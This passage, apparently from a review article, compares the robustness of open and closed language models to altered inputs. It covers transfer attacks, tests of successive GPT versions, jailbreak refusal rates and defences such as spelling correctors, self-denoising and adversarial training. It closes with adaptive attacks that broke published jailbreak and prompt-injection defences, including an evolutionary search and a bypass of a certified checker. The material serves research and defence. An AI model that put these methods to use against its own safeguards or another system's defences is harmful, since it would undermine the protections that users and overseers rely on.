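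The researchers also trained a model to paraphrase questions so that Qwen2.5-7B would answer them wrongly but other models would not. The training needed only the models' answers, so in principle the method could work against a closed model. Qwen's score fell from 81% to 71%, while the other models lost a few points at most. When the researchers tried to raise Qwen's score the same way, it rose only 5 points and Llama's fell by 16. They suggest that benchmark organisers could make such manipulation harder by regularly changing the wording of questions.

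### What a transfer rate can show

If a transferred example makes a closed model answer wrongly, and the original answer is still correct, the model has that weakness. If the example fails, the tester has learned only that this edit, which was fitted to another model, doesn't work on this one.

Suppose a search makes a surrogate fail on 80 of 100 questions, and the same altered questions make a closed model fail on 15. The search adapted to the surrogate but not to the closed model, so the 65-point gap doesn't measure how much more robust the closed model is. An attacker who could search on the closed model directly could keep the 15 successes and look for more, so its failure rate under that kind of attack is at least 15% and could be higher than the surrogate's 80%.

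The tester can raise the lower bound by using more surrogates. If examples from a second surrogate make the target fail on 20 of the 100 questions, and 10 of those failures are new, the bound rises from 15% to 25%. To allow for ordinary mistakes, the tester should also ask the unaltered questions as many times as the altered ones. The bound is only as reliable as the check that the altered questions keep their meaning, which cut CatAttack's 20% roughly in half.

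Transfer tests can still support a comparison between open and closed models if the tester replays the same examples on both. The tester makes the examples on one open model (the surrogate), then tries them on a closed model and on a second open model of similar skill. If both fail on about 15 questions, the drop from 80% comes from moving the examples to a different model. If the second open model fails on 50 while the closed one still fails on about 15, the closed model resists these examples better, although this may be only because it is less similar to the surrogate.

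Even this comparison needs a target that is actually closed, unlike the stand-in that Ehghaghi and colleagues used. With a real product, a transfer may also fail because a filter blocked the text before it reached the model, especially if the text is an unnatural string produced by gradient search. A tester who sees only a refusal or an error message often can't tell whether the example failed against the model or never reached it.

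## Repeated tests of successive versions

A tester can run the same set of altered questions on each new version of a model to see whether developers are making their models harder to fool. Liu, Cong and colleagues (2026) did this in *Robustness Over Time* with 33 models: ten versions of OpenAI's closed GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, thirteen Llama models and ten Qwen models. They concluded that newer versions were not reliably more robust, whether closed or open-weight. The evidence is better for the closed models, because many of the open models' scores seem to depend on how the test was marked.

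### How the study worked

The prompts had up to three parts: an instruction, three worked examples and a question. Liu and colleagues altered each part alone and in every combination. For example, they added a random string of letters and digits to the end of one instruction, and in one question they changed "happy" to "jovial" in a film review. The five tasks came from GLUE and included SST-2, which asks whether a review is positive or negative, and RTE, which asks whether one text follows from another.

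The altered instructions came from PromptRobust and the altered questions from AdvGLUE. Other researchers had made both sets using other models, so, as with any transferred examples, attacks aimed at the tested models could cause more failures. But every version was given the same test, so a worse score on a newer version is still informative.

Liu and colleagues ran each task three times, with the GPT models at a temperature of 0 and the open models at 0.6. The open models' answers were therefore more random, which is a problem when comparing them with GPT but less so when comparing one Llama version with the next.

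The study also included jailbreaks and a test in which the model had to choose between a correct answer and an invented one. The jailbreaks used each model's replies to improve the next attempt, so they did adapt to each version.

### A version that ignored the answer format

OpenAI identifies GPT-3.5 versions by date, with 0613 from June 2023, 1106 from November 2023 and 0125 from January 2024. The table shows their accuracy on SST-2 without worked examples. The drop rates come from the full tables in the preprint, Liu, Cong and colleagues (2023), and differ slightly from rates calculated from the accuracies.

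| GPT-3.5 version | Clean accuracy | Accuracy with altered instructions | Performance drop rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0613 | 87.4% | 55.6% | 37% |
| 1106 | 18.9% | 3.8% | 79% |
| 0125 | 58.3% | 43.0% | 26% |

The published paper gives version 0125's clean accuracy as 74.2%, which is probably a mistake. A fall from 74.2% to 43.0% would be a drop rate of 42%, not 26%. The preprint's introduction gives the clean accuracy as 58.3%, which is consistent with a 26% drop rate.

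Version 1106's low scores can't come only from failing to recognise positive reviews, since guessing between the two labels would get about half of them right. Liu and colleagues read its replies and found that it often ignored the required answer format. Suppose it was right 90% of the time when it used one of the two labels. Its score of 18.9% would then mean that it used a label in about 21% of its replies, and its score of 3.8% with the altered instructions would mean about 4%. On those assumptions, the altered instructions made the version worse at following the format and had no effect on its judgement of reviews.

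The results with worked examples support this explanation, because the examples show the model what an answer should look like. These are the drop rates on SST-2 for different combinations.

| What was altered | 0613 | 1106 | 0125 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction, no worked examples | 37% | 79% | 26% |
| Question, no worked examples | 39% | 45% | 28% |
| Instruction, with clean worked examples | 1% | 8% | 1% |
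| Question, with clean worked examples | 36% | 57% | 37% |

Adding three clean examples to the prompt almost eliminated the harm from a garbled instruction in all three versions, but did little against an altered question. For someone using a model to sort reviews, adding examples may have mattered more than the choice of version.

Whether GPT-3.5 became more robust between June 2023 and January 2024 depends on the measure. The January version had a lower drop rate, but the June version classified more of the reviews correctly with altered instructions (55.6% compared with 43.0%).

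### Ten closed versions compared

The next table shows average results for each closed version. The first column covers all five tasks, without worked examples and with the instruction, the question or both altered. The second is the share of disallowed requests that the model still refused, averaged over three jailbreak attacks. The last is how often the model chose the correct answer over the invented one; guessing would score 50%.

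| Version | Average drop rate | Refused under jailbreak attack | Chose the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, June 2023 | 20% | 23% | 73% |
| GPT-3.5, November 2023 | 37% | 44% | 64% |
| GPT-3.5, January 2024 | 18% | 26% | 69% |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 8% | 44% | 74% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 | 9% | 53% | 78% |
| GPT-4, January 2024 | 10% | 67% | 79% |
| GPT-4, April 2024 | 16% | 50% | 74% |
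| GPT-4o, May 2024 | 9% | 18% | 70% |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 8% | 32% | 76% |
| GPT-4o, November 2024 | 8% | 38% | 73% |

The drop rate roughly halved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, but later versions of GPT-4 didn't improve on the first, and the April 2024 version was clearly worse. GPT-4o hardly changed on ordinary tasks, though it became better at resisting jailbreaks. These figures support the study's main conclusion for closed models, at least up to November 2024, but provide little evidence about the closed models people use now.

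Part of the April 2024 version's decline was a loss of accuracy on clean text. On MNLI, a task similar to RTE, its clean accuracy with worked examples was 68.5%, compared with 85.9% for the January version. Altering the instruction lowered its accuracy by only another three points.

### Did safety training cause the decline?

The November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 resisted jailbreaks better than the other two versions but did worst on ordinary tasks. Liu and colleagues suggest that new safety systems caused both results. Outsiders can't check this because they can't see what OpenAI changed. The OpenAI announcement that Liu and colleagues cite as evidence is about "GPTs", customised versions of ChatGPT that users can build, so the systems it describes may not have affected the model they tested.

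Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B, an open model, on about 20,000 safety examples raised its refusal rate from between 14% and 17% to between 44% and 91%, depending on the attack. But its score without worked examples on SST-2, a test of classifying sentiment as positive or negative, fell from 83.8% to 52.2%, about what guessing would achieve.

This shows that safety training can damage other skills, but not that the safety content caused the damage. Fine-tuning a small model on 20,000 examples of almost anything might make it worse at labelling film reviews, and the study had no comparison model trained on the same amount of unrelated text. Liu and colleagues say the trade-off applies to all the models, but their GPT-4o results contradict this. The model's refusal rate roughly doubled between May and November 2024, while its drop rate stayed about the same.

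### Why the Llama and Qwen results are harder to use

Liu and colleagues report that newer Llama and Qwen models often did no better than older ones, and that larger models weren't consistently more robust. The scores are poor evidence for these claims, though they may be true.

When marking depends on matching an expected label, a new version's score could rise or fall because the model phrases its answers differently. Before its safety fine-tuning, Qwen2-7B scored 1.9% on RTE, which has two possible answers. That is far below chance, so most of its replies evidently didn't match the expected label. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty and note that Llama's tokeniser splits the label "not entailment" into five tokens.

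The drop rates also look wrong. When the SST-2 questions were altered and there were no worked examples, all ten GPT versions lost 26% to 46% of their clean score, while all 23 open models gained 9% to 55%. It's very unlikely that the alterations helped every open model and hurt every closed one.

The RTE figures suggest that the clean and altered results may have been swapped in the open models' tables. With worked examples and an altered question, all seven GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 versions lost exactly 19.7%, while eleven of the thirteen Llama models gained exactly 24.6%. A swap would turn a loss of 19.7% into a gain of almost exactly 24.6%, because 0.803 × 1.246 is almost exactly 1. If so, the open models' gains on SST-2 were losses of between 8% and 36%, not very different from GPT's. It's also odd that so many models have identical figures, unless each gave the same answer to every RTE question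 and the clean and altered sets contained different proportions of each label.

In the jailbreak tests, the base version of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, which has had no training in refusing requests, apparently resisted 83% to 91% of attempts. The chat version, which has had that training, resisted only 43% to 76%. The judge, GPT-4, was told to count a reply as harmless if it merely repeated the request. Base models often continue a text instead of answering it, so many of their "refusals" were probably failures to answer.

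Among the Qwen chat models, Qwen1.5-7B refused 25% of the disallowed requests before any attack, and the Qwen3 model of similar size refused 91%. Under attack, their average refusal rates were 15% and 17%. A tester who used only the original requests would have seen a large improvement in safety, but it almost disappeared when an attacker reworded the requests.

### A model that changes under the same name

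Liu and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 every week from January 22, 2024, using the names "gpt-3.5-turbo" and "gpt-4". These names are aliases that the provider can point at a different version without the user changing anything. On February 16, OpenAI switched "gpt-3.5-turbo" from version 0613 to 0125.

In the first weekly test after the switch, accuracy on both clean and altered text fell on SST-2, MNLI and QNLI (a question-answering task), but rose on QQP, which asks whether two questions mean the same thing. The paper dates the switch to February 2023, but a footnote gives 2024, and version 0125 didn't exist a year earlier. GPT-4's results barely changed, which makes it a useful control, since a fault in the testing would probably have affected both models.

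A change like this can make a model look less robust than either version is. A tester who measured clean accuracy on SST-2 on February 15 and accuracy with altered instructions on February 17 would have recorded 87.4% and 43.0%, a drop rate of 51%. The true rates were 37% for the old version and 26% for the new one.

Using the dated name instead of the alias prevents this mistake, but not on every provider's service. Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Service model deprecations and retirements* told customers that deployments of versions 0613 and 1106 with automatic updating switched on would start moving to 0125 on November 13, 2024. Anyone repeating the study on such a deployment after the move could have found that version 1106's strange behaviour had gone, without realising they were testing a different model.

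OpenAI says it notifies affected customers when it retires a model, but Liu and colleagues note that some smaller updates come without notice. They saw small fluctuations in GPT-3.5's results after the switch and suspected further updates. Ordinary variation between runs could also explain the fluctuations, and an outsider has no direct way to tell which was the cause.

### When the model no longer exists

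A dated model version stays available only until its provider retires it. OpenAI lists three stages: active, deprecated (still usable, with retirement announced) and shutdown, which its *Deprecations* page defines as no longer accessible.

Two of the four GPT-4 versions in the study, from November 2023 and January 2024, are no longer available. They were shut down on March 26, 2026, according to a user's post in *Deprecation notice*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum. The journal had published the study on March 9, so readers had 17 days to repeat its tests on those two versions.

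More of the study's closed models may soon be retired. *OpenAI API Shutdown Dates 2026* (2026), a guide on a third-party blog, lists "gpt-4", "gpt-4-turbo" and "gpt-3.5-turbo" among the names due to be retired later this year, and warns that requests to retired names will fail instead of moving to a newer model. The forum user gives October 23, 2026 as a date on OpenAI's latest list, but complains that the list includes the alias "gpt-4-turbo" and not the April 2024 version it points to. Researchers might not be able to tell from this which experiments they could still run in November.

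Academic publishing is slow compared with these schedules. OpenAI announced on June 2, 2026 that it would retire some older image models, and gave users until December 1, about six months. The journal took ten months to accept *Robustness Over Time*. A closed model could be in normal use when researchers submit a paper and unavailable by the time a journal publishes the paper.

A downloaded model doesn't have this problem, because its weights stay the same and the developer can't withdraw copies that people already have. Researchers still need to record the rest of the set-up, including the prompt format, the temperature and how they extracted answers. Brittlebench's two very different clean scores for Qwen3-32B show how much these choices can matter. But if two researchers get different results from the same weights, they can compare their set-ups and rerun the test until they find the cause.

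Because the Llama models are open, anyone with enough computing power can rerun them to check whether the strange drop rates in this study came from swapping the clean and altered results. The two GPT-4 versions have been retired, so people outside OpenAI could find out why they lost exactly 19.7% only if Liu and colleagues kept the original replies.

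## Experiments on defences

Anyone can put a spelling corrector in front of a model, but retraining the model to cope with misspellings requires its weights. Researchers have therefore mostly tried different defences on closed models than on open ones. On closed models they use wrappers, which change the input or the prompt but not the model. Wrappers are easy to try, though some hurt performance more than the typos do.

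### Correcting the spelling

*Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* illustrates typos with the question "Which option best explains why the ice melted faster on the metal surface?" Hitting a neighbouring key turns "explains" into "expkains", and swapping two letters turns "melted" into "meltde". A simple corrector replaces each word that isn't in its dictionary with the nearest one that is, counting every inserted, deleted or substituted letter as one edit.

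"Expkains" is one edit from "explains", and no other common word is as close. The corrector restores the question exactly, so the model receives the same tokens as it would without the typo. "Meltde" is harder because undoing the swap takes two substitutions, and "melt" and "melts" are also two edits away. Choosing "melt" would do little harm here, but in another sentence the wrong word could change the question. A corrector that counts a swap as one edit would correctly choose "melted".

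The study tested several wrappers on Llama-3.1-8B, with typos in a tenth of the input words. It used 100 questions each from BoolQ, which has yes-or-no questions about a passage, and GSM8K, which has school mathematics problems. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, calculated from the share of lost accuracy that each wrapper recovered.

| | BoolQ, wrong keys | BoolQ, swapped letters | GSM8K, wrong keys | GSM8K, swapped letters |
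|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 83 | 83 | 81 | 81 |
| Typos, no defence | 73 | 73 | 65 | 67 |
| Spelling corrector | 76 | 72 | 67 | 63 |
| Prompt that warns of typos | 58 | 65 | 61 | 60 |
| Model repairs the text first | 13 | 11 | 73 | 67 |

The corrector's effects amount to only one to four questions in 100, so they could be chance. Warning the model about typos lowered its score every time. Letting the model repair the text helped with one kind of typo in the maths problems, but its score on BoolQ fell sharply. The paper attributes this drop to the model rewriting facts in the passages. That can't be the whole explanation, because the score was below the roughly 50% that guessing yes or no would get. Most of the replies probably contained no usable answer.

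A larger repairer, Llama-3.3-70B, raised the BoolQ score with wrong keys from 72% to 80%, about the same as the score on the original text. It made no difference in the other three conditions.

Typos in numbers are particularly hard to correct. When character swaps changed a number in a GSM8K problem, 77% of the previously correct answers became wrong, compared with 33% when the swaps left the numbers intact. A corrector cannot detect that "48" has become "84", because both are valid numbers. The swap also changes the problem's correct answer, so a model that solves the altered problem correctly is marked wrong. Some of the lost accuracy in maths is therefore not due to fragility, and no defence should be expected to recover it.

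Correction can also damage correct text. *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), which is about robots that follow written commands, gives the example "put the pan on the tray". If the corrector's word list contains "pen" but not "pan", the command becomes "put the pen on the tray", and the robot may pick up the wrong object. People's names, drug names and technical terms carry the same risk. The corrector can also miss corruption, such as "st@ove" for "stove", if the symbol splits the word into pieces that match nothing on the list.

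The strongest input-cleaning defence in that study replaced each command with the nearest one from a fixed list of approved commands. This suits a robot with a few dozen tasks but not a chatbot, which has no such list.

### Cleaning up the characters

Some alterations are invisible to a spelling corrector's user because they replace a letter with a homoglyph, a character that looks the same but has a different code, such as the Cyrillic "а" for the Latin "a". Unicode, the standard that assigns these codes, has four normalisation forms for merging different encodings of the same character. For example, "é" can be one character or an "e" followed by an accent, and normalisation makes the two identical. *Data interference* (2025) explains that the forms cover characters that should always look and behave the same, and that some forms also cover characters that share an abstract meaning but look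 different.

Normalisation doesn't turn a Cyrillic letter into a Latin one, because they are different letters. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026), which describes a detector of AI-written text, therefore first replaces look-alikes using a hand-made table. It then simplifies quotation marks and dashes, strips accents, removes invisible characters and collapses repeated spaces. All this takes almost no computing time. The detector worked better when its developers trained it on raw text and cleaned text only at the time of use, because cleaning the training data removed altered examples it could have learned from.

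Character cleaning damages text that needs the characters it changes. Stripping accents turns "exposé" into "expose", and a table that replaced every Cyrillic look-alike would put Latin letters into ordinary Russian words. Character cleaning also doesn't help with misspellings such as "expkains", which contains only normal letters.

### Repairing the instruction

Rewriting works better on a short instruction than on a long passage. *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions* (Agrawal, Alazraki and colleagues, 2025) altered the instructions for three classification tasks but left the texts to be classified unchanged. One instruction began "Evaluate the sentiment of the given text". A typo attack changed "Evaluate" to "Evaluane", and TextFooler changed the opening to "Estimating the emotion".

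The main defence, self-denoising, shows the model some examples of repaired instructions and asks it to repair a new one. An iterative version repeats this until the text stops changing, up to five times. The table shows the average performance drop rates for two open-weight models, Llama 3 8B and Flan-T5 Large.

| Defence | Typos | Word swaps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.7% | 17.4% |
| Self-denoising, once | 1.6% | 13.0% |
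| Self-denoising, repeated | 1.5% | 12.5% |
| Repeated, with a model fine-tuned for repairs | 3.0% | 7.2% |
| Majority vote over several rewordings | 3.7% | 13.0% |
| Aligning internal states | 5.3% | 11.3% |
| Replacing improbable words | 11.0% | 18.2% |

Self-denoising removed about four-fifths of the harm from typos but only slightly more than a quarter from word swaps. A word swap such as "Estimating the emotion" contains no misspelling, so the model is less likely to restore the original words. The fine-tuned repairer did better on word swaps, perhaps partly because some of its training pairs came from PromptBench, the same library as the test instructions.

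None of the defences changed clean accuracy much. The amount of computation they need differs more than one would expect from the number of model calls. Repairing an instruction takes five calls for a whole dataset, which adds almost nothing when the model then classifies thousands of texts. Voting requires the model to classify every text once for each rewording.

These results are consistent with the failures on BoolQ. A model can reconstruct a predictable instruction, such as "classify the text as positive or negative", from a few intact words, but a passage contains facts that the model can't reconstruct and may alter. *CREME* (2025), a study of code models, adds that self-denoising improves the prompt rather than the model's own robustness, which matters when comparing models.

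### Filtering out improbable text

Another wrapper measures how surprising the input is. The usual measure is perplexity, which for a text of n tokens is

PPL = exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(tᵢ | t₁ … tᵢ₋₁))

where p is the probability that a language model gives each token after the ones before it. If every token has a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. Misspellings and the strings from gradient search tend to raise it, so a filter can reject any input above a threshold. The filter can use a small open model to calculate the probabilities, which means that it also works in front of a closed model.

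Using perplexity to repair text is less successful. Agrawal and colleagues masked the words that contributed most to an instruction's perplexity and chose replacements that lowered it. This made the drop rates worse (last row of the table), likely because the most probable word is often not the original one. In "Evaluane the sentiment", for example, "Share" might fit as well as "Evaluate" but would change the instruction.

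*Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* reports a similar gap between finding errors and fixing them. Its detector combined three signals, namely rare words, surprising tokens and words that the tokeniser had broken into fragments. It scored between 0.77 and 0.81 on F1, which penalises both missed errors and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. The repair step restored the original word only 67% to 70% of the time, and it never significantly improved accuracy across four models and two tasks. A wrong but fluent replacement can be worse than a typo because the text no longer shows any sign that the original word is missing.

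A filter could instead prompt the user to retype a flagged sentence. This avoids bad repairs, but it would inconvenience people who write unusual names or make harmless mistakes. It would also miss a change such as "film" to "films", because the result is still probable text.

### Prompts tested on closed models

The wrappers with the best results on closed models change the prompt but not the question. In *RoCoIns*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) wrote the instructions as Python-style code. A class name stated the task, comments described it, and a function outlined how to choose the answer. They never ran the code, but thought its structure would make the model less likely to misread the task.

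The tests used two closed OpenAI models, GPT-3.5-turbo and text-davinci-003, on altered examples from AdvGLUE and a set of restaurant reviews. Every prompt included four or six worked examples. For GPT-3.5-turbo, changing the instructions from English to code cut the attack success rate from 20.9% to 17.3%, and replacing half the worked examples with altered ones cut it to 15.3%. Accuracy on altered text rose from 70.5% to 74.7% and then 76.1%. On clean text, the code-style prompt scored 86.1% and the English prompt 85.6%, but the study reports no clean-text score for the version with altered examples.

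One of the eight test sets reverses the opinion that the question asks about, which changes the correct answer, so its items aren't adversarial examples. Leaving out all the restaurant reviews doesn't weaken the result. On the five AdvGLUE tasks, the full method cut the average success rate from 21.0% to 14.7%.

Ordinary worked examples may have mattered more than the code. Without worked examples, attacks on GPT-3.5-turbo succeeded 34.7% of the time on average, although the AdvGLUE part of that figure comes from another study. Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced the rate by only about a point, in line with the small benefit in other comparisons. More reasoning can even make a model less robust. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, GPT-5.4 lost 14.7 points to wrong-key typos with high reasoning effort and 9.3 with none, though the test used only 100 questions per task.

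In *Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models on Coding Tasks*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) asked models to sum up a Python function in one word. They developed the attacks using a small model with 48 million parameters, then transferred them to larger ones. The attacks added print statements and code that never runs, renamed variables and rewrote true-or-false values, without changing what the function did.

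The experiments tested three kinds of prompt. The first included altered functions among the worked examples. The second had a human-written instruction to remove the added statements before answering. For the third, GPT-4 wrote the instruction after being given examples and a description of the alterations. The table shows the attack success rates.

| Model | No defence | Altered examples | Handwritten instruction | Instruction by GPT-4 |
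|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (closed) | 29.5% | 30.2% | 24.7% | 6.1% |
| GPT-4 (closed) | 21.0% | 14.6% | 16.6% | 3.9% |
| Claude Instant 1 (closed) | 25.1% | 9.7% | 19.2% | not tested |
| Claude 2 (closed) | 23.0% | 10.9% | 21.0% | not tested |
| CodeLlama-7B (open) | 53.3% | 66.7% | 74.4% | not tested |

When GPT-4 used the instruction it had written itself, it got 3.9% of the altered functions wrong, compared with 5.0% of the same functions in their original form, so the alterations no longer did any measurable harm. This instruction differed from the handwritten one mainly in naming every type of alteration and requiring the code to keep its original logic.

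The handwritten instruction lowered the attack success rate against Claude 2 by only two percentage points, and with it the model got 17.6% of the unaltered functions wrong. The 17.6% figure somewhat overstates the harm, because the test included only functions that each model had first answered correctly, so a new prompt could not improve a model's score.

The successful instruction also depended on knowing the attack. When the researchers used an LLM to write misleading print statements, five per function, the attack succeeded 21.9% of the time against GPT-4 with no defence and 22.2% with the same instruction. Altered worked examples cut the rate to 8.8%, so a defender who had tested only the original attack would have chosen the less effective prompt.

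### Adversarial training

With the weights, a developer can change how the model itself responds to altered text. Adversarial training looks for weights θ that solve

min_θ E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max_{x′ ∈ C(x)} L(F_θ(x′); y) ]

where C(x) is the set of permitted alterations of x. The inner part is the attacker's problem, to find the alteration that raises the loss L most. The outer part is the developer's, to choose weights that keep the average of these worst losses low. In practice the developer attacks the current model, trains it on the results and attacks again, because the new weights may have new weaknesses.

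Adversarial training made the classifiers in Howe and colleagues' experiments much harder to fool, but it takes a lot of compute because the search for good token swaps runs the model many times for every training example.

A cheaper method alters the embeddings and skips the search over tokens. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, used this version:

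1. Add a small random change δ to the embeddings e.
2. Take one step along the gradient that raises the loss.
3. If δ is now longer than a limit ε, shorten it to that length.
4. Update the weights to lower L(e; y) + L(e + δ; y), the loss on the clean text plus the loss on the altered embeddings.

Suppose ε is 0.5 and the step produces δ = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. Halving it gives (0.3, 0.4), which is within the limit. The procedure takes about three forward and backward passes per batch, compared with one for normal training. Learning to tolerate altered embeddings is meant to help the model tolerate real edits to the text too.

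### When training protects against the wrong attack

Tamber and colleagues tested how well a defence against one attack protects against others. They used three kinds of open-weight model that score text. A retriever finds passages relevant to a search query, a reranker ranks those passages, and a reward model rates chatbot replies, usually to train another model. Scores make failure easy to define. A model fails if it scores an irrelevant passage above a relevant one, or if adding an unrelated sentence raises a good passage's score.

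Training on actual edits added a penalty of w · max(0, s(x′) − s(x))², where x is the original text, x′ is the edited text, s is the model's score and w sets the penalty's strength. If an edit raises a text's score from 2.0 to 2.5, the penalty is 0.25w, and if the score falls, there is no penalty. The next table shows how often inserting an unrelated sentence raised the score after training at medium strength.

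| Training | Retriever | Reranker | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 31.2% | 21.1% | 2.3% |
| Simple typos and word edits | 29.5% | 23.0% | 1.8% |
| HotFlip token swaps | 30.2% | 21.8% | 2.0% |
| Altered embeddings | 28.2% | 20.1% | 2.0% |
| Inserted content | 10.2% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| All four combined | 10.4% | 0.3% | 0.03% |

Training against token swaps or altered embeddings gave little protection against inserted sentences, and training the reranker on edits made the problem slightly worse. This makes sense because a new sentence isn't a small change to any existing word. But any rise in the score counted as a successful attack, so some of the rises may have been too small to affect a real search.

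Training on inserted content also gave weak protection against HotFlip. The attack's success rate against the reranker rose from 97.9% to 100%, and it needed fewer edits. The same training gave reward models more protection, raising the average number of edits HotFlip needed from 94 to 142.

Combining the methods gave the broadest protection, but it didn't stop long searches. HotFlip still fooled the retriever every time, although it needed an average of 24 edits instead of 16. Against the reward model, its success rate fell from 95% to 65%. The researchers allowed up to 512 rounds of edits and found that shorter searches made models look more robust than they were. That many edits could replace most of a passage, so these aren't small changes in the usual sense.

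The combined training caused little or no loss in ordinary performance. The average effectiveness score rose from 57.0 to 57.7 for retrievers and from 61.5 to 62.4 for rerankers, but fell from 63.3 to 62.9 for reward models.

The more robust reward models also produced slightly better chatbots. In one comparison, an LLM judge preferred the chatbot trained with the robust reward model 46.3% of the time and the one trained with the normal reward model 42.6% of the time, with the rest tied. Training a chatbot with a reward model reinforces replies that score well even if they aren't good, so it acts as an attack on the reward model.

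### Training with varied tokenisation

Typos harm a model's performance partly by breaking words into unfamiliar fragments. Developers can make these fragments more familiar by splitting words differently each time the model sees them in training. Steger and colleagues tested this on the spelling questions where random splits had lowered a normally trained Llama-1b's accuracy by 29.8 points.

The experiments started with an existing method, StochasTok, which repeatedly splits a token into two smaller tokens from the vocabulary. With a moderate amount of splitting during fine-tuning, accuracy fell by only 0.5 points on the random splits. But the method can't produce every split. For instance, it never divides "revolution" into "re", "vol" and "ution", because the first step would have to produce either "revol" or "volution", and neither is in the vocabulary.

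An attacker can look for splits that training missed, so the researchers wrote methods that choose evenly among all possible splits with a given number of pieces. Under a search for the most harmful splits, the normally trained model scored 6.1%, while one trained with the most flexible of these methods scored 69.6%. Clean accuracy stayed between about 93% and 96% across versions. Fine-tuning used 10,000 examples, each split in ten random ways. Running the finished model takes no more computation than before.

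One version of this defence avoids retraining by putting examples with unusual token splits in the prompt. Ten such examples raised Llama-8b's accuracy on randomly split spelling questions from 70.3% to as much as 81.8%, but gains on most other benchmarks were much smaller. The method still requires control over the tokeniser.

The attacks in these experiments changed how the text was split into tokens but not its letters, so they don't show how much the training would help with typos such as "expkains". The training is still promising for typos because it prepares the model for fragments without requiring a guess at the original word. *Towards Self-Robust LLMs* (2026) similarly argues for training models on altered prompts, since a model that copes with errors needs no separate repair step each time someone uses it.

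### What an outsider can't separate

Only the code study tried the same defences on open and closed models, and its one open model, CodeLlama, was a poor choice. It got 9% of the unaltered functions right, largely because it wrote long explanations instead of the one word the task called for. The results for *RoCoIns* all come from closed models, and the experiments with spelling correctors, instruction repair, adversarial training and varied tokenisation all used open ones. These results don't show whether a given defence helps closed models more than open models of similar skill.

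An outsider can add a wrapper to a closed model because the wrapper needs only the model's input and output text. Some providers also let customers fine-tune a closed model on their own examples, which could include misspelt questions. But the provider decides which training methods to offer, and customers don't normally get the gradients, embeddings or control over the tokeniser that the stronger methods need.

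Defensive instructions in the prompt make it hard to tell how much of a closed model's robustness comes from its training. Adding one instruction cut the attack success rate against GPT-4 from 21.0% to 3.9% without changing the network. If a provider put a similar instruction in its hidden prompt, outsiders would measure only the lower rate and might credit the model's training. With an open model, a tester can measure the success rate both with and without the instruction.

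Testers can add the same defence to an open and a closed model, but the comparison may still mislead because the closed model's provider may already use one. Suppose two networks each answer 60% of misspelt questions correctly on their own and 75% with a spelling corrector. One is open, and the other is closed and runs behind a corrector that its provider doesn't disclose. A tester would record 60% for the open model and 75% for the closed one, then add a corrector to both and find that it helps only the open model. The closed network would seem more robust and less in need of correction, although the two networks are equally vulnerable.

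## Tests by attackers who adapt

Researchers often test a defence with a fixed set of attacks, which is called a static test. A real attacker can study the defence and change tactics after each failure, and adaptive tests try to reproduce this. Nearly all the large adaptive tests measure jailbreaks and prompt injections, so their success rates don't apply to reworded exam questions. They still help compare open and closed models, because some gaps that look large in a static test shrink when the attacker adapts.

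### Why a static test flatters a defence

Suppose a defence blocks 99 of the 100 attacks on a public list. A static test on that list gives an attack success rate of 1%, but an attacker who has the list needs only the one attack that works. The list can also go out of date, because developers may have trained newer models to refuse attacks that worked on earlier ones. A low rate may then only mean that the model has been trained to refuse those particular texts.

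Schwinn and colleagues warned in 2023 that research on LLMs could repeat a mistake from research on image classifiers. Later studies had broken most of the new defences in that field, often with standard attacks that existed when the defences came out. To make tests comparable, Schwinn and colleagues asked researchers to specify what the attacker may change, how many tokens the attack may use, what hidden instructions the model has and what output counts as a success. A defence tested under narrower limits is more likely to fail when someone loosens them.

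Schwinn and colleagues bypassed a defence that another team had published with a mathematical guarantee. The defence used a second model to check every part of a prompt for harmful instructions, and the guarantee applied only to prompts that contained such instructions. Schwinn and colleagues wrote a prompt in which the checking model found nothing harmful, but the target model still gave a harmful reply. This single example doesn't show how often such an attack would work, but it does show that the guarantee covered fewer attacks than it seemed to.

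### Twelve defences tested again

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, ran adaptive attacks on twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the researchers work at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. They considered attackers with white-box access, black-box access with the model's output scores, and black-box access with only its replies. They allowed attackers a lot of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence would hold at all, not how much computing power it would take to break.

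Their automated attacks all propose texts, score the results, and use the best ones to propose more. One uses gradients, and another uses reinforcement learning to train an attacking LLM on its own scores, with five tries in each of 32 sessions. A third is an evolutionary search in which an LLM rewrites earlier attempts, with up to 800 queries per scenario.

The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original papers had mostly reported rates near zero. Two of the defences only changed the prompt, one by marking the trusted text and the other by repeating the user's request. Static attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, while the evolutionary search succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against a model trained to resist injections, the success rate rose from 2% to 96%. Against a detector called MELON, the search succeeded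 76% of the time with no information about the defence and 95% of the time with full details.

The 95% figure for the two prompting defences doesn't hold for every model. On GPT-5 Mini, the search succeeded 47% of the time against one and 69% against the other, compared with 75% with no added defence. The fall from 75% to 47% suggests that one of the prompts may have helped GPT-5 Mini, although Nasr and colleagues say that such prompts offer no improvement over an undefended model. Each rate comes from about 80 scenarios, and results varied a lot between runs, so the fall from 75% to 69% could easily be chance.

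The researchers also held a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants could watch the model's actions but didn't know which model they were attacking. At least one participant succeeded on each of the 29 scenarios that the evolutionary search also tried, while the search succeeded on 69% of them. This compares a large group of people with a single run of the search, and the best individual who tried all 29 succeeded on 75%.

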